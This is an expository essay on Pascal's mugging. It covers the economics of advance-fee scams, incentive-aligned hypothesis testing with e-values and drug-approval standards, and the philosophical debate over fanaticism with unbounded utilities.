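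A reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 post pointed out that paying also encourages impostors, who could interfere with the decision-maker's response to a real threat. If they have already taken all her money, she can't pay someone who can carry out his threat. Deaths could therefore result from paying as well as from refusing.

The policy does not work for rewards, because she loses the payoff when it deters a genuine offer, whereas she is better off when it deters a genuine threat. Impostors are still a reason for caution, since anyone can repeat an offer that has worked once. Another reader calculated that someone who owned all the money in the world, and paid $10 each time for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, would have a 94% chance of going broke before winning anything. But a decision-maker who maximises expected utility would still pay, because a large enough reward makes the remaining 6% chance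 of winning worth more than all that money.

Threats and offers are also hard to tell apart. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the stranger asks the decision-maker for $5 to save people inside his own simulations from dying. If he put them in danger so that he could ask for the money, a known policy of refusing would have kept them safe, but if they were dying anyway, her refusal leaves them to die. His words are the same in both cases. Whether he is making a threat or an offer depends on how he would have behaved if he had known that she would refuse.

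Some claimants would have acted the same way whatever the decision-maker's policy. In one version of the story, the stranger says he is settling an old debate among his people about how to sum expected utilities, and wants to show a video of the encounter at a conference. A refusal might suit him as well as a payment. Others might threaten everyone they meet without checking anyone's policy, or might enjoy killing.

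The commitment removes the ordinary extortionist's motive, but a genuine claimant might be indifferent to it. Although such claimants may be very rare, a decision-maker with unbounded utility can't ignore them when she considers whether to adopt the policy. Even if she gives the possibility a chance of one in a googol, 3^^^^3 deaths outweigh everything else in the calculation.

### Could he do the opposite?

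A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post objected that the stranger might kill the people even if the decision-maker pays him. He might also spare them if she doesn't pay, or punish those who give in. If paying is as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, the two possibilities cancel out and she keeps her $5. Hiller and Hasan's preferred defence, that refusing may be just as likely to bring an enormous reward, works the same way.

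Another reader argued that the stranger's promise deserves very little weight. If he really comes from outside our world, what we know about how often people keep their word may not apply to him. If he doesn't, he has already told an outrageous lie for profit.

But the two probabilities have to be exactly equal, because any difference, however small, is multiplied by 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky argued that someone who calculates them without wanting them to match has no reason to expect that they will.

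The reader replied that the difference might be negative, so that paying does more harm than good. Yudkowsky answered that this causes the same problem. The decision-maker would keep her $5, but she would also have to give up everything she owned, if necessary, to stop a friend from paying the stranger for her.

If the stranger asks for $5 and the stakes are worth $10³⁰ either way, the two probabilities must agree to within 5 parts in 10³⁰ for the cancellation to work. If he adds ten zeros, they must agree ten billion times more closely. The difference between them has to shrink at least as fast as 1/N, and the mere existence of an opposite possibility gives no reason why it should. A 1/N discount on the claim itself would give a reason, whether it came from the leverage penalty or from competition among liars. But then she no longer needs the cancellation, because the discount already limits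 what his promise is worth.

### The letters from Nigeria

In an email advance-fee fraud, a stranger promises the victim a large sum but asks for a smaller one first, much like the mugger in Bostrom's example. Many of these emails tell of stolen millions and corrupt officials in Nigeria, even though many people associate that country with this kind of scam and the scammer could tell a more believable story.

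Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, found that 51% of such emails catalogued on one website named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named another West African country. He doubts that the scammers are stupid, because the fraud takes inventiveness and skill in manipulation. His explanation is that the email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply leads to a long correspondence, which is wasted effort if the other person backs out before sending money.

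An outlandish email can earn a scammer more than a plausible one because, although it puts off some victims, it also puts off most of the people who would reply but never pay. If a correspondence costs him C and a successful one earns him a net gain of G, he makes a profit only if more than C/(G + C) of the people he writes back to end up paying. Suppose C is $20 and G is $2,000, so he needs more than one victim in every 101 replies. If a plausible email brings 10,000 replies and 50 victims, he gains $100,000 from the victims, spends $199,000 on everyone else and loses $99,000. If an outlandish email brings only 500 replies and 25 victims, he gains $50,000, spends $9,500 on everyone else and makes a profit of $40,500.

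Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley counted the emails scammers send and had no data on which ones succeed. Beginners may copy the Nigerian story because copying it takes little effort and it has worked before, while a few scammers with better stories make more money. The objection is fair, because Herley's arithmetic shows that an implausible story can be profitable but not that scammers use it for that reason.

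Herley's analysis suggests that people can fight back by replying to scammers but never paying, which makes real victims harder to find. In one of his calculations, when potential victims fall from one person in 100,000 to one in a million, the share of the population that scammers defraud falls by a factor of about 3,500.

The liar model has only one decision-maker, so the liars name whatever number she will pay for. Real scammers face millions of people who respond differently to the same story, and on Herley's account an absurd story selects the most gullible. It could also select someone who isn't gullible but maximises expected utility. She may be almost certain that the email is a fraud and still send the money because the promised sum is so large, which makes her as good a prospect for the scammer as someone who believes the story.

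## Demanding evidence in proportion to what the claimant gains

A mugger spends nothing to make his offer, so a decision-maker learns little from it. A drug company, by contrast, has to pay for a clinical trial before a regulator will approve its new drug. Economists and statisticians have used this case to work out how strict a test should be when the person who takes it profits from passing. In their theory, called principal-agent hypothesis testing, the principal is the decision-maker (here the regulator) and the agent is the claimant (here the company).

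### A trial worth running on a useless drug

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) starts with a drug trial that costs $10 million. A useless drug passes it 5% of the time and an effective drug 80% of the time. The company knows whether its drug is effective, but the regulator doesn't.

Suppose a trial costs a company $10 million and passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug can expect $5 million in revenue from the trial. It would lose $5 million on average, so it stays away, and every drug the regulator approves is effective. If approval is worth $1 billion and the trial is unchanged, the same company can expect $50 million and gains $40 million on average after paying for the trial. If companies then test 20 useless drugs for every effective one, an average of one useless drug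 passes for every 0.8 effective ones, and about 56% of approved drugs are useless.

Cutting the rate of false approvals to 0.5% removes the company's motive to test a useless drug, because the drug would bring in $5 million on average and cost $10 million to test. The stricter standard also rejects more of the drugs that work. If the trial's results follow a normal distribution, an effective drug that passed 80% of the time at the 5% standard passes about 46% of the time at the 0.5% standard. The company would need nearly twice as many patients to bring the pass rate back to 80%.

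### Tetenov's rule

*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) gives the general rule. A false claimant's expected reward is the false-approval rate times the value of approval, R. He has no motive to take the test if this reward is no more than the test's cost, C, so the false-approval rate must be at most C/R. If the test costs $10 million, the limit is 10% when approval is worth $100 million and 1% when it is worth $1 billion.

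Under this rule, the test deters companies from submitting useless drugs. If it works, the regulator never tests one. But she has to commit to the standard in advance. Once only good drugs were being submitted, she would be tempted to approve them all without looking at the results, and if companies expected that, they would submit useless drugs again.

Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, contrasts this with a regulator who receives the same trials whatever standard she sets. To be certain of never losing on average, she would have to reject everything. When claimants respond to the standard, she can have the same guarantee and still approve good drugs.

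He estimates the limit for an average drug by dividing $119.2 million, the cost of the last stage of trials, by $802 million, the profit that approval brings. The result is 14.9%, much looser than the conventional 5%. Drugs in the top tenth sell 5.5 times as much, which lowers the limit to 2.7%.

A claimant who fails may pay to try again. If one attempt loses money on average, repeated attempts do too, as long as he pays for each. Letting one payment cover many attempts is more dangerous. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find that a regulator should correct for the number of hypotheses to the extent that research costs don't rise with that number. If a single $10 million trial tested ten claims, each worth $1 billion, the limit on the chance of approving any given claim if it were false would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

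### Paying by the strength of the evidence

A reward can grow with the evidence instead of being all or nothing, as approval is. In the contracts that Bates and colleagues study, the claimant pays C for a test and then receives a licence to earn up to an amount that depends on the data. They call a contract incentive-aligned if no claimant with a false claim can expect to receive more than C.

These contracts correspond exactly to a statistical tool, the e-value. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define it as a non-negative test statistic whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the claim is false. The proof takes one step in each direction:

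- Suppose a contract is incentive-aligned. Its reward is never negative, and for a false claimant it averages at most C. Divide the reward by C. The result is never negative and averages at most 1 for a false claimant, so it is an e-value.
- Suppose E is an e-value, and the contract pays C × E. The claimant's profit is C × E − C, or C × (E − 1). E averages at most 1 for a false claimant, so his profit averages at most zero.

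Suppose a man says he can foresee 80% of coin tosses. He pays $10 to be tested on ten tosses, and the decision-maker opens an account for him with $10 in it. Each correct call multiplies the balance by 1.6 and each wrong one by 0.4, which are the likelihood ratios 80/50 and 20/50. If he is only guessing, he is right half the time, so his average balance stays the same after each toss and he can expect to end with the $10 he paid. If he is telling the truth, each toss multiplies his average balance by 1.36, and he can expect to end with about $216.

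An e-value has no cap, unlike the likelihood ratios in Huber's test, but a false claimant rarely gets a large one. When the claim is false, the e-value averages at most 1, so the chance that it reaches 100 or more is at most 1%.

The drug trial fits the same pattern. At the 5% standard, a useless drug has a 5% chance of earning 100 times its costs, so the ratio of reward to cost averages 5 and is not an e-value. The ratio would be an e-value at the 1% standard, where it averages exactly 1.

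### Why she can offer every safe contract

The regulator usually doesn't know how many claimants are lying, so Bates and colleagues look for the maximin choice, the one with the best worst-case result. They prove that a set of contracts is maximin exactly when every contract in it is incentive-aligned.

In the worst case every claimant is a liar, and the decision-maker's payoff can't exceed zero, since approving a false claim only hurts her. Incentive-aligned contracts achieve zero because no liar can expect to profit from them, so liars stay away. Under any other contract, some kind of liar expects a profit, takes the test and sometimes passes. If every claimant is that kind of liar, she loses.

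This argument is incomplete, because a regulator who refuses everyone also gets zero in the worst case. She has reason to offer more because incentive-aligned contracts attract only honest claimants, so adding another to the menu brings in no liars and may suit some honest claimant better than the contracts already there. If the benefit to the regulator increases linearly with the claimant's reward, the best menu contains every possible e-value, each multiplied by C. The menu is infinite but easy to run, because the claimant proposes a contract and the regulator checks only that a liar couldn't expect to profit from it.

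An honest claimant who wants the highest expected reward will choose an all-or-nothing test with a false-approval rate of C/R, as in Tetenov's rule. With the $10 million trial, a company that stands to gain $1 billion picks a 1% test, and a company that stands to gain $50 million picks a 20% test. If the second company's drug is effective, it passes about 95% of the time, compared with 80% at the conventional standard. The regulator doesn't need to know what approval is worth to either company, because each reveals it by its choice.

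### What drug regulators let through

Bates and colleagues compare three simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) standards for approving drugs. They assume the trials cost $50 million, a low figure, because a bluffer would run small, cheap trials. The table shows the average profit from submitting a placebo under each standard.

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
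|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a stronger result | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The standard of two successful trials deters bluffers until approval is worth $80 billion. The standard in the last row is looser than the FDA's usual practice, though the agency approved the drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers who won't pay for doubtful drugs, so bluffing is probably less profitable than the table suggests.

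*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) lets the company choose the size of its trial and counts rejected good drugs as errors too. It defines a critical standard at which a company whose drug is exactly as good as existing treatments breaks even. A stricter standard prevents no further false approvals, since companies with worse drugs have already stayed away, and it discourages some companies with better drugs. The regulator should therefore never set a standard stricter than the critical one.

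From rough public data, they estimate a critical standard close to 5% for drugs with typical revenues. For heart drugs, the median fixed cost is $141 million and the median revenue is about $3.6 billion, a ratio of 4% before adding per-patient costs. For a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, they estimate a critical standard between 10% and 20%, so a 5% test could deter companies from seeking approval for effective drugs that earn less.

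The match with 5% is weak evidence for their conclusion that their model captures the economics of drug approval. Their revenue figures for cancer drugs run from $1.5 billion to $50 billion, and over that range the ratio of median fixed cost to revenue falls from 43% to 1.3%, so some revenue in that range was bound to give 5%. They also compare their result with a single test at the 5% level, whereas a placebo has only a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing the two-trial standard.

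### What paying for a test reveals

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, treat a claimant's decision to pay for a chance at approval as evidence, and use it to limit the share of approvals that are false. A claimant who pays C for a chance of winning R must think he has at least a C/R chance of passing. If a false claim passes with probability at most τ, the chance that his claim is false and passes anyway is also at most τ. The share of approved claims that are false is therefore at most τ divided by C/R. If the regulator sets τ at a quarter of C/R, no more than 25% of approvals are false.

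The same limit on the expected numbers of true and false approvals applies even if claimants' beliefs are wrong, as long as claimants as a group don't lose money in expectation. This condition fits drug companies, which go out of business if they keep losing money, much better than it fits individuals who sincerely believe their own false claims.

Payment alone proves little. Suppose C/R is 1% and τ is 0.25%. A company that pays for the trial shows only that it thinks its drug has at least a 0.75% chance of working. The 25% limit comes from combining the payment with the test.

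*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) extends the analysis to claimants who dislike risk and to uncertain rewards. Risk aversion makes liars easier to deter. Suppose a company's entire wealth is $20 million and it values each doubling of its wealth equally. It will spend $10 million on a chance of $1 billion only if the chance of approval is at least 15%, while a company indifferent to risk needs only 1%. The 5% standard that failed in the original example would therefore keep this company from submitting a useless drug, but its risk aversion would also keep it from testing a promising drug with a 10% chance of approval. The results don't cover claimants who enjoy risk, and a claimant with nothing left to lose may act as if he does.

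### Making exaggeration unprofitable

An incentive-aligned contract stops people with false claims from profiting, but people with true claims may still exaggerate. Suppose the man who foresees 80% of coin tosses says that he foresees all of them. The multipliers become 2 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one. He has only an 11% chance of getting all ten right, but if he does, he collects $10,240, so his expected reward rises from $216 to about $1,100.

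*Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that when the claim concerns the size of an effect and the measurements follow a normal distribution, every claimant with a real effect also does better by reporting a larger one. A nuisance parameter is something that affects the data but isn't what the decision-maker wants to know, such as the amount of noise. If the contract relies on the claimant's word about the noise, someone with no effect can profit by understating it. If he claims an effect of 1 and says the noise is 1 when it is really 2, he would receive about 4.5 times his fee on average.

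Ramdas's solution rewards accuracy. For a $10 fee and a reported effect m, one version of his contract pays

10 + 5 × (K(x − m) − K(x)),

where x is the measured result and K is a bell-shaped curve that equals 1 at zero and falls away on both sides. The payment is highest when the result lands near the claimant's figure and lowest when it lands near zero. If the true effect is 2 and the noise is 1, a claimant who reports 2 can expect $12.23. If he reports 10, he can expect $8.70 and loses money. Someone with no effect who reports 2 can expect $7.77. The true figure is the best report whatever the amount of noise, so neither side needs to know it.

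This works only if the decision-maker can rule out certain rare, very large losses. Suppose a machine pays $1 every time anyone uses it, and its owner wants a reward for proving that it makes money on average. Another machine pays $1 almost every time but loses $999,999 once in a million uses, so its average is exactly zero. The chance of seeing that loss in 100 trials is about 1 in 10,000. A contract that gives the second owner no expected profit can therefore give the first owner a profit of at most about 0.01% of his fee. The loss could be even rarer and larger, which would lower that limit further, and Ramdas proves that no valid contract leaves the first owner any expected profit. The problem disappears if payoffs can't fall below some known level, even if they can be arbitrarily large.

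### Sending the mugger for a test

Tetenov's rule depends only on what the test costs the claimant and what he gains by passing it. Bostrom's mugger gains the same wallet whether he promises 10 quadrillion happy days or a googolplex, so naming a larger number doesn't help him. If the test requires only the effort of asking, the decision-maker can pay no more often than she did when liars could approach her and leave freely. If asking takes no effort, she can never pay.

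To pay more often than that, she needs a test with a known error rate and a claimant who pays for the test. Both are hard to arrange in an alley. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of calling ten coin tosses correctly, but a conjurer who brings his own coin may do it every time. The rule has to hold for every false claimant, including the best cheat, and a fee deters guessers but attracts conjurers. Ramdas assumes the decision-maker can verify the experiment, and calls strategic data manipulation "arguably impossible to handle".

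Passing the test may also earn the claimant money from other people. If she alone will pay him $5 because of the ten tosses, a fee of half a cent is enough to deter guessers. If a thousand other people will each pay him $5 when they hear that he passed, the fee has to be about $4.90.

### Deposits and payment on delivery

She could also ask for a deposit. The mugger takes the wallet, leaves something of value with her, and gets it back when he delivers the reward. If the wallet holds $5, a $5 deposit leaves a liar with no net gain. If he might fool her into believing that he has delivered, the deposit must be $5 divided by the chance that she catches him, which is $10 if that chance is 50%.

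A deposit protects her from deluded claimants as well as liars, because she keeps the money if the reward never comes. By contrast, money spent on a clinical trial is gone whatever the result. But a deposit requires the claimant to trust her. Collecting deposits from people who believe in their own powers reverses the Nigerian fraud, because the person who hears the promise takes money from the person who makes it. A third party should therefore hold the deposit.

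Payment on delivery is simpler. The mugger could produce the happy days first and collect the wallet afterwards. A liar gains nothing from this arrangement, which only slightly delays payment to a genuine magician.

One contract Ramdas studies is close to this. A claimant says that his payoffs, which are never negative, average more than 1. He pays a fee, and the decision-maker pays him the fee multiplied by whatever payoff arrives. Only an honest claimant can expect to get back more than his fee. But the contract rewards every honest claimant only if the decision-maker can pay without limit. Suppose the payoff is 2 million one time in a million and zero otherwise, so that it averages 2. If she can pay at most 1,000 times the fee, this claimant can expect only a thousandth of his fee back, although his claim is true. Ramdas proves that no contract with a cap on the payment, judged on a single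 payoff, can reward every honest claimant.

These arrangements also work only if she can tell whether the claimant has delivered. She can't check on 3^^^^3 people outside the Matrix. If a liar can always say he saved them, she has no chance of catching him, and no deposit is large enough to deter him. Yudkowsky's version is harder still because it is a threat. Once she pays, the stranger delivers by killing nobody, which is also what happens if he is bluffing.

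The mugger can also refuse the terms. He might say that the magic works only if Pascal pays first, or that his people's laws forbid deposits. Suppose that every liar would refuse to be paid on delivery, but only one genuine magician in a hundred would. The refusal then lowers Pascal's probability that the mugger is genuine from 1 in 10¹⁶ to 1 in 10¹⁸. The expected value of 10¹⁸ happy days falls from 100 Utils to 1, which is what the wallet is worth to him. The mugger can raise the expected value above the wallet's value again by promising ten times as many days.

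The terms therefore protect a decision-maker only if she keeps to them whatever the claimant promises. A regulator who plans for the worst case keeps to them because she only wants to be sure of not losing. But Tetenov proves that a regulator with a prior over the proposals she might receive always sets a looser standard than the one that deters every bad proposal, since letting in a few slightly harmful ones gives the good ones a better chance. Pascal's prior includes a magician who can give him any finite number of happy days. The larger the promise, the more expected value Pascal loses by turning away the rare magician who can't accept his terms. If the promise is large enough, he does better by dropping the terms and paying everyone who asks.

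## Accepting the arithmetic

Pascal ends up paying everyone who asks because he lets a large enough payoff outweigh any improbability. Many philosophers reject any theory with this consequence, but fanatics accept it. In their best arguments, fanatics claim that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to accept something worse. These arguments don't assume that one should maximise expected utility, since that is the rule in dispute.

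*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) illustrates the view with a choice about how to give away $2,000. One charity distributes bednets and will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, this research might allow blissful minds to run on positronium forever. A fanatic would fund the research even if the donation had only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the difference, provided enough lives were at stake.

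Wilkinson shares the intuition against fanaticism but doesn't trust it. He cites one experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. People who treat a 1% chance as zero are poor judges of a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. This weakens the intuition but gives no reason to accept fanaticism.

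### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on her deathbed. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. She accepts, and he keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

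| Trades accepted | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 followed by 100 zeros | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades she will almost certainly die that night. Every trade looked like a great improvement, yet the last ticket looks much worse than the one God gave her. Beckstead and Thomas show that she has only three ways to respond:

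- She can be reckless and agree that the last ticket is better than the first. Taken as a general attitude, this is very nearly the same thing as fanaticism.
- She can be timid and refuse one of the trades. At that point she turns down any finite number of extra years, not just ten times as many, to avoid a slight drop in probability. However strictly one defines "slight", a timid person does this somewhere.
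- She can have intransitive preferences, so that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas mostly set intransitive preferences aside because these already have a large literature. Someone worried about muggers has a particular reason to avoid such preferences. If she prefers the first ticket to the last, the devil can sell the first one back to her for a fee and start again.

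### The cost of refusing a trade

Wilkinson concedes that some readers will find refusing one trade easier to accept than fanaticism. After all, when the ticket already offers an enormous number of years, even a slight risk of losing them is serious.

Beckstead and Thomas reply with a case where the original payoff is modest and unlikely. A raffle gives a 10% chance of switching on a machine that saves 1,000 people. Suppose a timid decision-maker thinks this is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however large. An engineer offers to redesign the machine. If the raffle switches it on, the new machine saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. The new machine is plainly better, because when switched on it almost always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer.

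The next redesign saves either 100,000 people or 998, and so on. After 1,000 redesigns, the machine saves either 10¹⁰⁰³ people or nobody, so the raffle now gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³. If each redesign was an improvement, this raffle is better than the original, and the timid decision-maker was wrong. To keep her view, she must refuse a redesign that is 99 times as likely to save ten times as many people as it is to save one fewer.

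Wilkinson adds a dilemma about scale for a decision-maker who thinks that no one-in-a-trillion chance of saving people, however many, is better than saving 1,000 for certain. He asks how she would compare such a chance with saving one person for certain.

Suppose a decision-maker prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving some number of people, V, to saving one person for certain, but doesn't prefer the same chance of saving 1,000 × V people to saving 1,000 for certain. Multiplying both payoffs by 1,000 then changes her preference. A bounded utility function leads to this result. Suppose instead that she never prefers a gamble at those odds to a sure benefit, however small the benefit. Her preferences must then jump somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty. There will be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no payoff at the lower is better than a trivial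 benefit at the higher. A probability threshold leads to this result. Wilkinson finds both results absurd.

### Lives in a distant galaxy

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timid people must let their choices depend on events they can't affect. Suppose a decision-maker can create happy lives nearby with either a small plan that has a 0.1% chance of creating a million lives or a large plan that has a 10% chance of creating N lives. The large plan is a hundred times as likely to succeed, and N can be as large as we like, so she should choose it.

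Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that a distant galaxy contains a million people. Neither plan affects them, but they exist in exactly the cases where the large plan would succeed.

| | 10% of cases | 0.1% of cases | 89.9% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy, whatever she does | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Total with the small plan | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| Total with the large plan | N + 1 million | 0 | 0 |

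When she counts everyone, the small plan gives a 10.1% chance of a million lives, and the large plan gives a 10% chance of N + 1 million. If she is timid about this drop in probability, no value of N will make her prefer the large plan. The people in the distant galaxy have changed her decision, although she cannot affect them. Every timid view has this result for some numbers.

Wilkinson's version takes its name from an old objection to judging populations by their average happiness. If the average is what matters, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson shows that people who reject fanaticism face a similar problem if they accept stochastic dominance, a principle that few decision theorists dispute. Under this principle, one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely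 to reach some level.

Suppose the decision-maker can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving V people. She rejects fanaticism, so she thinks the long shot is no better than the certain option, however large V is. But she cares about the total value of the world, and she is unsure how much value the past contained.

For any given total, the sure option makes the difference in reaching it only if the world would otherwise fall short by at most 1,000 lives, which is extremely unlikely if her uncertainty is spread widely enough. The long shot makes the difference whenever it pays off and the world would otherwise fall short by at most V. With enough uncertainty and a large enough V, the long shot is more likely to reach any given total, so she must prefer it after all.

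For a Cauchy distribution, she need only think there is an even chance that the past was more than a billion lives better or worse than her central estimate. Her uncertainty about ancient Egypt can hardly be that large. But Wilkinson cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is of the right kind, at least for long shots with a probability of one in a billion or more.

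Wilkinson then supposes that her uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists still have much to discover. She could study it for years until she knew exactly how much value its history contained. Whatever she learned, that value would add the same amount to both options, and she would conclude that the long shot is no better. Yet until she does the research, she must prefer the long shot. Wilkinson calls this deeply irrational and thinks it is more absurd than fanaticism.

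### A gamble better than all its prizes

Fanatics have a comparable problem. Suppose a fanatic values every year of life equally. She prefers a 1/2 chance of 3 years to 1 year for certain, a 1/4 chance of 13 years to 3 for certain, a 1/8 chance of 105 years to 13, and a 1/16 chance of 1,681 years to 105. Under fanaticism this list never ends, because some payoff is always large enough for the next step. All these chances can be combined into one gamble, with a 1/2 chance of 3 years, a 1/4 chance of 13, a 1/8 chance of 105 and so on.

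The gamble is better than 3 years for certain, because its 1/4 chance of 13 years would be better by itself. It is better than 13 years for certain because of its 1/8 chance of 105 years, and so on. The fanatic therefore prefers the gamble to every prize it could give her.

Beckstead and Thomas use gambles like this to show that a reckless person must give up one of two plausible dominance principles:

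- If A turns out at least as well as B whatever happens, then A is at least as good as B. The argument above uses this principle when it says that the whole gamble is at least as good as its 1/4 chance of 13 years alone.
- If A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B. Apply this to two independent tickets for the same gamble. Ticket A is better than anything ticket B could pay, so A is better than B. But the same reasoning makes B better than A.

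A claimant could exploit this. Suppose he gives her a ticket and it pays 1,681 years. She would rather have a new ticket, so he can offer her one in exchange for the 1,681 years and a small fee. She will want to exchange whatever the new ticket pays too, so she never keeps a prize.

Paul Christiano's online post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* also discusses conflicts between unbounded utilities and dominance principles. Beckstead and Thomas call this problem a serious objection to recklessness, and the timid theories they consider avoid it.

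Beckstead and Thomas also show that recklessness makes a person obsessed with infinity. If a tiny chance of some finite payoff is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be better too. So if Pascal accepts the mugger's arithmetic, he has to let any chance of an infinite reward outweigh everything finite, as in his own Wager. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that is almost certain, and correct, that infinite payoffs are impossible. If its members are obsessed with infinity, they will probably spend nearly all their resources looking for an infinite payoff when they could have built a utopia.

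### Principles that count against both sides

In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) uses gambles with infinitely many possible prizes to attack the arguments about distant events. A natural basis for the galaxy argument is separability, the principle that if one plan is better than another, it stays better when the same distant population is added to both. Russell shows that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters.

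Lottery W creates 2 lives if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds, but each prize is one life smaller (1, 3, 7 and so on). So W is better than either X or Y. By separability, W here plus another W in a distant galaxy is better than X here plus Y there.

But suppose that all the lotteries use the same coin tosses, and an extra toss decides which of X and Y creates one life, while the other creates twice as many lives as W, minus one. This gives X and Y exactly the odds described above.

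| First heads | Lives from W | Lives from X and Y, in either order | Total from two copies of W | Total from X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First toss | 2 | 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Second toss | 4 | 1 and 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Third toss | 8 | 1 and 15 | 16 | 16 |

The totals are always equal, so the two copies of W can't be better. A defender of the galaxy argument can avoid the contradiction by restricting separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which is enough for the argument. But the reason for believing separability was that distant, unaffected people are irrelevant to the choice, and this would support the unrestricted principle just as well.

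Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument has a worse problem. It depends on the principle that if the decision-maker would judge A to be no better than B whatever she learned, she shouldn't judge A better than B now. A fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance violates this too. Suppose she compares two independent gambles, each of which she judges better than any prize it could pay, and the second has slightly larger prizes than the first. She prefers the second. But once she learns what it paid, she will have only a finite prize, which she won't prefer to the first gamble. She knows this in advance, just as Wilkinson's archaeologist knows what she will conclude. Russell and his co-author Yoaav Isaacs have defended a closely related principle that also rules out fanaticism.

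Russell finds that a weaker principle, limited to questions with finitely many answers, can still support a form of fanaticism given further assumptions. He concludes that every consistent position is strange and that he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. The raffle is the better argument for fanaticism, and his objections don't apply to it because every machine in it has finitely many outcomes.

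The debate continues in peer-reviewed journals. *Noûs* published Beckstead and Thomas's paper in its June 2024 issue. *Ethics*, which had published Wilkinson's defence, also published Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024). In *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023), accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, Wilkinson replies to Russell and Zach Goodsell and argues that the premises of an Egyptology argument can still be justified.

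### Being only 1% fanatical

Beckstead and Thomas show that, on one popular view of moral uncertainty, a decision-maker who is unsure whether value has an upper limit is still a fanatic. Suppose she is 99% confident in a theory that puts an upper limit on value, and 1% confident in a theory on which saving N lives is always worth N. If she weighs the theories as she would weigh any other uncertainty, saving N lives is worth at least N/100 to her, which has no upper limit as N grows. Her 99% confidence only means that the mugger may have to promise about 100 times as much as he would if she were certain of the second theory.

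Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this may be a reason not to weigh moral theories this way. One alternative is for the decision-maker to act on whichever theory she finds most probable. She would then be safe as long as her confidence in the fanatical theory stayed low.

### When a fanatic meets the mugger

A fanatic doesn't have to hand the mugger her wallet. Fanaticism is a view about gambles whose probabilities are fixed. If the probability is fixed at 1 in 10¹⁶, some payoff is large enough to make the gamble worth taking. But the mugger names a payoff and leaves her to decide how probable it is. She can assign a lower probability to a larger promise and still be a fanatic.

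Suppose her wallet is worth one happy day to her, and her payoff-discounting prior makes every promise worth a thousandth of a day. She refuses them all. She would still trade the wallet for a ticket in an honest lottery with a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ happy days, because she knows the odds and they give the ticket an expected value of 100 happy days.

A reader commenting on Christiano's post similarly says that unbounded utilities are basically fine as long as extremely good and bad events are unlikely enough. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that people may recoil from reckless choices partly because they suspect a trick. If the odds really are known, the reckless choice might be reasonable.

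This defence requires a payoff-discounting prior with no exceptions. Suppose the fanatic is almost certain that her prior is right, but allows one chance in 10³⁰ that the mugger will deliver whatever he promises. If he promises 10³² happy days, the offer is worth 100 days to her, and she pays. She can't dismiss that chance as someone who ignores tiny probabilities could. She must also pay if new evidence makes the promise probable enough, since she refused only because it was so improbable.

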